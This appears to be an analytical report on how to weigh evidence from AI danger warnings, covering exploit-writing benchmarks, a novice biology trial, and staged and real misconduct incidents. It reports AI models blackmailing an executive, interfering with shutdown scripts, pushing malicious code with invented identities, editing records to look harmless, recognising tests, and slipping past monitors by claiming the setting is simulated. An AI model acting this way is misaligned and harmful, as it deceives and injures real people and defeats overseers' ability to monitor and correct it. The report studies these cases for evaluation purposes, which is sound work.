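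Another test used about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash a model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Carlini and colleagues also described Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

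A model might do well on published flaws because it has memorized how people exploited them. Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published instructions when it attacked old Linux flaws. Anthropic later tested it on Firefox and Windows flaws that became public only after its training data ended. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the model produced exploits in hours, while people had needed weeks.

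Anthropic restricted the model because attackers might benefit first, although it expected defenders to gain more in the long run. It gave access to eleven large organisations and more than 40 others so that they could repair important software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so it couldn't describe them without helping attackers. For some, it published a digital fingerprint of the relevant document so that readers can later confirm that the company already had the document in April. As Carlini and colleagues concede, a fingerprint doesn't prove anything about what the document contains.

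This evidence was unlike anything OpenAI had offered in 2019. GPT-2's samples showed that a model could write plausible text, but the harm depended on whether propagandists were short of it. By contrast, the people who maintain a program can check whether a reported flaw exists. The failure of the narrow GPT-2 warning is therefore almost no evidence about whether Mythos Preview can write exploits. It is still relevant to how much harm would follow if anyone could use the model, because in both cases the developer had to guess what strangers would do.

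### Independent tests

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from a British government body that had been testing AI models' cyber capabilities since 2023. In one set of tests, the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tests, none of which any model had solved before April 2025.

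The institute had also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6, the next best model, never did. That difference is thin evidence, because if two equally good models had three successes between them, all three would go to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The average number of steps completed was more informative, at 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6.

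Every model had faced the same tests, so nobody could have chosen them afterwards to make Mythos look exceptional. But the simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and said it couldn't tell how the model would do against good defences.

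In April the model also failed to finish a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early tests by outsiders used an unfinished version. In May the institute published results for the version that Anthropic's partners received. That version finished the industrial attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while all other models had failed every time.

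Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests, mostly of skill at writing exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released around the same time, was two or three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

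Epoch AI was much less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, but those organisations had also begun to spend far more on looking. If the number of flaws found rises in proportion to the searching, 3.6 times as much searching would produce all of May's increase with no improvement in the model. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage lay mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered.

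Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, which makes it a stronger signal than its predecessors, but they had already been advancing on the same scale. If the trend held, ordinary progress would have produced an equally capable model by about November 2026. So even on this evidence, the dispute over exploits was about whether defenders needed those seven months.

### How many of the findings were real?

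Critics first wanted to know how often Mythos Preview was wrong, and some early evidence came from curl. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes how somebody with access to the model scanned curl for him in May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", because he saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had.

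Those earlier tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and Stenberg points out that they had found the easy flaws first. Whichever tool goes last will find least, so the scan can't show which tool would have done best on untouched code. Either Mythos Preview had no special ability to find serious flaws that the others had missed in this program, or few were left. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any mistakes.

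Anthropic later published results for a much larger set of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. It said that outside security firms, or in a few cases its own staff, had checked these findings, judged 90.6% of them real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. These figures are predictive values, which are what a maintainer with a pile of reports needs. They are less favorable than the first figures, from April, when Carlini and colleagues said that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports.

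The security company VulnCheck doubted a later version of the 90% figure. Five months after the launch, Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixed flaws in 113 projects, and more findings that were duplicates or had been withdrawn by Anthropic. Duplicates don't support VulnCheck's doubt, because a flaw that two people report is usually real. Withdrawn findings might, but a total that combines the two doesn't show how many were mistakes. The small number of fixes is also hard to interpret, since Anthropic says that human checking is what slows the process down.

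The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to "trust us". The complaint is fair, because although keeping unpatched flaws secret is responsible, it also protects a company that has overstated its findings. Anthropic had promised to release the documents behind its fingerprints within 135 days of reporting each flaw, so outsiders should be able to check at least those.

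### Small models and missing defences

AISLE, a company that makes its own AI tool for finding flaws, claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had publicised. This supports Epoch AI's view that finding flaws was not new. But recognising a flaw in a passage already picked out is much easier than finding it in a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 passages, ten of which contain a flaw, and a small model flags 90% of the flawed passages and 20% of the sound ones. It would pass AISLE's kind of test nine times in ten. On the whole program, it would flag about 2,007 passages, of which nine would be flawed. Someone would have to check them all, whereas a model that can write an exploit can do much of that checking itself. AISLE's result also does not weaken the claim about exploits.

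The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, which is a better objection to how people used the result than to the comparison between the models. Both models attacked the same weakened target, so the increase from 2 to 181 reflects a real difference in skill. But it doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had 181 ways into somebody's laptop. Anthropic had made the same point about Opus 4.6, saying that Firefox's other defences would have stopped its "crude" exploits.

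Two further results suggest that the skill doesn't depend on a weakened target. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview combined four flaws into an attack that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's, though for now readers have only Anthropic's word for this. The second result is easier to check: Mythos Preview also improved greatly on ExploitBench, a test in Epoch AI's index that leaves the standard protections of Chrome's JavaScript engine switched on. But success on that test means running code inside the browser's sandbox, which an attacker would still have to escape.

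### Why was there no catastrophe?

Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch had led to no disaster by June. Epoch AI replied that those comparisons had used either an unfinished version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. On newer, harder tests, Mythos Preview was well ahead.

Few people could use Mythos Preview, so the quiet months after April are very weak evidence about the model itself. GPT-5.5 is more informative, as Italy was in the dispute over the year 2000, but only to the extent that the two models are alike. The evidence also depends on the prediction being tested, since two quiet months would be strong evidence against a confident forecast of disaster but very weak evidence against a forecast of a 10% chance. Anthropic had said that the transition "may be tumultuous" and gave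 no probability, so the quiet spring could neither confirm nor refute its warning.

A successful attack can also stay hidden for months. Curl's maintainers were so tired by the summer that they refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July. No emergency followed. Writing as the break ended, Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but he also said that nobody could yet know whether attackers had gained from it. (The unauthorised actions that Mythos 5, a later model, took during tests raise a separate question, because no attacker had asked for them.)

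### Was the warning marketing?

Schneier called Anthropic's programme "a fantastic PR move", and Riedl had said much the same of OpenAI. They were surely right that the publicity was valuable. A company that calls its model dangerous is also calling it powerful, and customers and investors pay for powerful models. Anthropic's share price rose even during the RSA rumours of November 2026.

A company's motive to exaggerate makes its announcement weaker evidence. Suppose that before the announcement there was a 10% chance that the new model was seriously dangerous, and that the company would warn about 90% of dangerous models. If it would also warn about 3% of harmless ones, the warning raises the probability of danger to 77%. If a desire for publicity would lead it to warn about 30% of harmless ones, the probability rises only to 25%. If it would be equally likely to warn whether or not a model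 was dangerous, the probability stays at 10%.

But that person should still look at the other evidence. The developer's motive has no effect on whether a weak model passes a British government test. If the results of an outside test were ten times as likely with a dangerous model as with a harmless one, they would raise even this complete cynic's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 53%. Simon Willison, a software developer quoted by The Decoder, wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but that in this case he expected the caution was justified.

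Giving up sales would make a company's warning more credible, but it is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up. It kept Mythos Preview off general sale but planned to charge its partners $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. The $100 million in credits presumably cost Anthropic less than that, since they paid for its own product. OpenAI gave up less with GPT-2 in 2019, mostly some goodwill among researchers.

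Critics such as AISLE and VulnCheck have interests too, since both work in security and could lose customers to a successful rival. Stenberg had no obvious stake and is the most convincing critic, but his evidence concerns finding flaws in one unusually well-tested program. Schneier says flatly that Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but Epoch AI called the matter unclear in its review. Neither man's criticism addresses the exploits, for which the independent evidence is strongest.

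### The record by November

In October 2026, curl's maintainers put out a release a few weeks early to fix a flaw they rated high severity, the first with that rating since 2023. The release also fixed 21 less severe vulnerabilities. Stenberg did not say whether AI had helped find the serious one, though by then AI was involved in almost every report.

In early November an Anthropic service called OSS Scanner sent curl a list of 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Anthropic doesn't appear to say which model it uses. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives his team's verdicts, which can be set beside the earlier figures:

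| Reports to curl | Share that were real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Before the decline | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Below 5% |
| First weeks of 2026 | 0 of 20 |
| From March 2026 | 15% to 16% |
| Mythos Preview scan, May 2026 | 1 of 5 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 5 of 45 (11%) |

Another 36 of the 45 reports in the last row described genuine bugs that the team didn't consider security problems, so the row isn't the relapse it appears to be. Only four were worthless, and one of those recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The team had also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. In 2025 the typical bad report described a problem that didn't exist, whereas these mostly described real problems and exaggerated their importance. A maintainer should discount the two kinds differently, because reports of nonexistent problems waste time, while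 exaggerated reports of real ones still improve the program.

By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In April Stenberg had expected close to 50 for the whole year, and he was already calling that an explosion. Almost all of the vulnerabilities were minor, and he was considering leaving Anthropic's programme if its findings stayed so trivial. The flood of discoveries Anthropic predicted has therefore reached at least one important program, with many AI tools contributing to it. It is still unclear whether attackers have gained as much as Anthropic feared, and curl's figures can't settle this because they count only reported flaws.

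## What do alarms raised by AI safety tests show?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what the model did in tests. Developers also restrict models because of dangers that their tests have failed to rule out, and researchers have raised alarms about models that behave badly in staged scenarios. Until the summer of 2026, most of the evidence came from tests, so critics could say that it showed little about what happens outside them.

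### "We cannot rule it out"

A precautionary designation is a developer's decision to treat an AI model as dangerous because tests could not rule the danger out. Anthropic made one in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against weapons misuse before establishing that the model needed them. OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company applied the High safeguards although it said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this.

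Designating a model as potentially dangerous is not the same as predicting that it will cause harm, so a year without harm doesn't refute the designation. If the model was dangerous, the safeguards may have prevented the harm. Only a better test of what the model can do would show that the designation was unnecessary, and even then it might have been a sensible decision on the evidence available.

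The value of these statements still depends, as with warnings issued for publicity, on how often the company makes them about harmless models. If it starts saying "we cannot rule it out" about nearly all of them, the statement hardly raises the probability of danger. This can happen even if the company is honest. As models improve, harmless ones also start to get full marks on the old tests, so those tests can no longer rule out danger.

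OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity in February 2026, when, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the level above High. OpenAI's 2025 framework reserves that level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra had reached Critical.

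Within 25 days, OpenAI went from saying what the tests couldn't rule out to saying what the model could do. Outsiders with access could disprove the second claim if it were false. The change indicates that OpenAI didn't use "cannot rule out" as a permanent formula. But the company made both statements about its own product, and a confirmed cyber capability doesn't show that the earlier designations for biology were right.

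A decision that a model hasn't crossed a threshold can be just as hard to interpret as a decision that it has. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a November 2026 commentary on one of Anthropic's safety reports, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that marginal decisions like this come down to "vibes". In one exercise that Anthropic reported, 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model hadn't crossed the next biology threshold, but objects that nobody had said what score would have crossed it. His complaint is fair, because outsiders learn little from a developer's statement that a model is below a threshold if nobody has said what result would cross it.

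### A trial with novices

The High level for biology depends on whether AI helps novices, and Hong and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025, either with AI models or with only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was a harmless stand-in for work that someone making a virus might need to do. In the AI group, 5.2% completed this sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

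Those percentages represent 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. Because only nine people succeeded, a standard 95% interval includes everything from AI cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to AI nearly tripling it. The result is only about 2.5 times as likely if AI made no difference as if AI doubled the success rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

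The trial is therefore evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists, although some people had inferred from the models' high scores on written biology tests that they did. It doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to say in July 2025 that it couldn't rule out meaningful help, because the trial couldn't rule out a doubling, which would probably count as meaningful.

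Whether the null result applies to later models depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, which comes mainly from practice, better advice might not help much and the result should still hold. If the models gave poor instructions or couldn't diagnose a failed step, a better model could remove the obstacle. The trial didn't settle which explanation was right, so it isn't a good reason to dismiss a warning about a model from late 2026. The Mythos 5.2 exercise is more recent but can't replace the trial, because its participants produced written reports and judged for themselves how much the model had helped.

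### Staged misconduct in 2025

Other tests measure what a model will do with the abilities it has. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In another widely reported test, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes interfered with a script meant to shut it down, including in 7 of the 100 runs where it was told to allow the shutdown.

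Summerfield and colleagues, several of whom worked at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), criticised research of this kind in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and then "bird". Some researchers took this as a new compound word, but she might have been naming two things she saw. Summerfield and colleagues thought research on AI "scheming" was making similar mistakes by relying on anecdotes, attributing human motives too readily, and lacking a clear theory of what would and wouldn't count as scheming.

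A result of 96% over many runs is more than an anecdote, but it shows only how the model behaves in one scenario. Lynch and colleagues deliberately blocked the model's other options, so 96% can't be an estimate of how often an AI assistant will blackmail anyone. A more serious difficulty in the same paper is that Claude Opus 4's behavior varied with whether it said the situation was real. When they asked it to consider this question, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said the situation was a test.

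Changing a test's instructions can also change its result. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, repeated the shutdown test but told the models that allowing shutdown took priority over the task. The models then complied every time, which suggests that confusion about conflicting instructions explained much of the original result. Palisade later reported that several newer models still interfered with shutdown in some runs despite explicit instructions not to, so confusion may not explain all of the interference.

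### Quiet tests and a noisy summer

The tests that came shortly before the incidents of 2026 gave little warning of them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5 described the alignment risk, roughly the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions, as "very low". Anthropic later said that its checks before release had not revealed misconduct as severe as that in the incidents. Each result may still have been accurate about what it measured, because a model that doesn't sabotage research can still do something reckless in a hacking exercise.

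In July, UK AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that some of the models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

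| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Anthropic found four incidents, covering seven runs, in which its models had broken into real systems during exercises. In the one that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari describes two more incidents from July. In one, OpenAI's models reached internal data at the AI company Hugging Face, and in the other, a Meta model altered a real website's database. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that by late October Google and China's Moonshot AI had also disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents.

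People found more incidents once they began to look, just as reports of drug reactions rise after a newspaper scare, so this cluster doesn't by itself show that models suddenly became worse in July. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but the company didn't discover it until August, after its first search missed the relevant records.

The incidents reached real people and computers, so the complaint that everything had happened in fiction no longer held. They didn't show how often such things would happen elsewhere, because they all arose in tests. AISI warned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions.

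### Replaying a case with one fact altered

A single incident can't show whether a model tends to behave that way or whether something odd about the test caused the behaviour once. The model's written reasoning is not enough to settle the question. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. In September it withdrew that reading and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements.

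A better test is to restart the model many times from a chosen moment in the record of the incident, with nothing changed. If the model rarely repeats the action, the original was largely a fluke, but if it nearly always does, the model tends to act that way, at least from that point in the record. Researchers then change one fact in the record and repeat the process. Any difference in the rate beyond chance must come from that change, because everything else is the same.

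A replay can also show that good behaviour was a fluke. In one Anthropic incident, an unreleased research model identified its target as real and stopped. In most replays it carried on, so Anthropic concluded that the original stop may have been luck.

In October, Anthropic and AISI published separate replay studies of the attempt on the software project. In AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks. A simulator supplied the responses to the model's actions, so nobody outside could be harmed. Infobae reports the main rates from Anthropic's study.

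| Replays by | Restarted | What the researchers changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before the attack | Nothing | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Anthropic | Before the attack | Added a warning that its actions could harm real people | Began it in 13% |
| Anthropic | During the attack | Nothing | Stopped of its own accord in 2% |
| Anthropic | During the attack | Added evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
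| AISI | As it was about to submit the code | Made 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider | Continued in every replay |
| AISI | At the same point | Made the same edits and added a section saying not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |

The attack occurred 83% of the time once the model had reached this situation, so it wasn't a fluke in that situation. The chance of an attack in a new run also depends on how often runs get that far. If 1 run in 40 did, the attack would occur in about 2% of runs.

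If the model had attacked only because it mistook a real person for part of the exercise, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. A warning mostly worked when given early but had almost no effect later. Anthropic calls this "momentum" and thinks the model's own progress notes had led it to treat its plan as sound. That would also explain why AISI's 16 edits, made once the plan was well advanced, failed while Anthropic's early warning mostly worked. But the changes differed in wording as well as timing, so the comparison between the two studies is less reliable than the comparisons within each.

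In AISI's last two rows, an outright prohibition stopped the model in 22 of 25 replays, while 16 edits implying harm to a stranger did not stop it in any. The model seems to have been much better at following an instruction than at working out for itself that the instruction was needed.

Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned the model separately. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, and it attacked anyway when they let it resume. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said the attack would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

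Mythos 5 gave some very weak reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. Plenty of human programmers use such assistants, so the file is about as likely to appear in a real project as in a simulated one. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that all of them pointed towards a simulation. Honest confusion should produce some mistakes in the other direction, so they suspect "motivated reasoning", which starts from the conclusion that lets the task continue.

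### Did the model recognise the replay?

The replays have their own weakness because they really are simulations. If a model attacks after writing that the scenario is a simulation, what it wrote is correct. A model that behaves well may have detected that it is being tested.

Whether a model recognises the test matters most for the newer models. Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of replays, while three other models, including Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, attacked in 0% to 13% of replays from the same starting point, according to Infobae. The lower rates could reflect improvements in Anthropic's training, but they could also reflect test recognition. A model would attack in 13% of replays overall if it recognised the test in 84% of them, behaved well in all of those, and attacked at the old rate in the rest. Järviniemi and colleagues think test recognition may explain part of Opus 5.5's good result,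 because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be under evaluation. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these replays because it was too aware of the simulation.

An earlier set of tests has the same problem. Anthropic simulated its own worst incident, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. AISI's researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even then, since Mythos 5 made the same statement in July when it was false. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test, however, is weak evidence of what it will do when it suspects nothing.

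### Faulty tests or confirmed warnings?

Some critics blame the people who ran the tests. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* argues that giving hacking agents internet access and relying on prompts to contain them creates the conditions for misconduct "(and another AI scare)". AISI conceded much of this. It had allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters, and never told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to infer there was no legitimate solution. In Anthropic's four incidents, the internet access was a mistake, and the models' prompts stated that they had none.

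The set-up explains how the models could reach real people, but it doesn't explain everything they did. Mythos 5 misbehaved even in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Other models faced the same kind of challenge and mostly kept to it. If every run had been equally likely to go wrong, the chance that at least nine of the ten bad ones would belong to Mythos 5 is about 1 in 3,000. (The real evidence is somewhat weaker than that. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and the faulty prompts may not have affected every model equally.)

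Others suspected that companies wanted publicity, or regulation that would hurt their rivals. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes Bruce Schneier rejecting this. He thinks OpenAI tried to turn its incident into a publicity success and failed, but it "makes no sense" to him that companies would set their own models up to fail. His view carries some weight because he had earlier called the launch of Mythos Preview "a fantastic PR move".

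The critics are most convincing about ordinary use. A customer asking a released model to tidy a spreadsheet has little reason to fear what happened in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI ran Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that protect generally released models, and says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour immediately. Anthropic is assessing its own safeguards, but the claim is plausible for an attack this overt.

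People who had worried about the staged tests could still claim some confirmation. They had warned that a capable model might deceive or harm people to reach a goal, and one then tried to deceive a real person without anyone suggesting it. But the model in the blackmail scenario was also trying to avoid replacement, while investigators of the 2026 incidents found no aim beyond finishing the task. The July events therefore support the warning about recklessness much more than the warning about hidden goals.

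Anthropic and UK AISI described the novelty of the incidents differently. In September Anthropic wrote that its own four incidents were more severe than anything it had reported before but were not "a new kind of misalignment", noting that the models had worked alone and had not concealed evidence. That assessment did not include the AISI case, in which an agent offered to collaborate with other agents and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. UK AISI called the behaviour "new". Infobae reports that in October Anthropic described the use of false identities as a severe dishonesty it had never seen in its internal evaluations. The underlying tendency to press on with a task was familiar, but earlier tests had not predicted how far a model would take it, so their mild results are a poor guide to how severe the next case will be.

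### How often are the automated judges wrong?

Nobody can read millions of transcripts, so researchers use AI models to look for misconduct, but these models also raise false alarms. One of the few published error rates is for a filter that blocks risky actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that the filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which a model had overstepped. If 1 action in 10,000 oversteps, those figures imply that only about 2% of the filter's alarms are true. That rate may be acceptable when a false alarm delays a programmer by a few seconds, but such alarms would be a poor basis for announcing that a model had misbehaved.

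Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further incidents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. Nearly all the flags led to nothing grave, but 1.9% isn't a false-positive rate for misconduct, because the first stage looked only for signs of internet access.

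Evaluators more often publish how well the judges that grade misconduct tests agree with human readers than how often those judges wrongly flag harmless runs. Omitting this false-positive rate matters little when the difference between results is as large as 83% against 13%, but it matters a great deal when the rates are small. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs will report misconduct in about 1% of runs by a model that never misbehaves. Similarly, misclassifying 3% of transcripts could account for the whole difference between Mythos 5 stopping in 2% of replays and in 5%.

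Misses are harder to measure, because researchers must already know about the misconduct that the judge overlooked. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, on the records of its three main incidents. They caught two but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. A monitor that accepts such claims will rarely flag innocent behavior, so a low false-positive rate is reassuring only if the developer also reports how much real misconduct the monitor misses.
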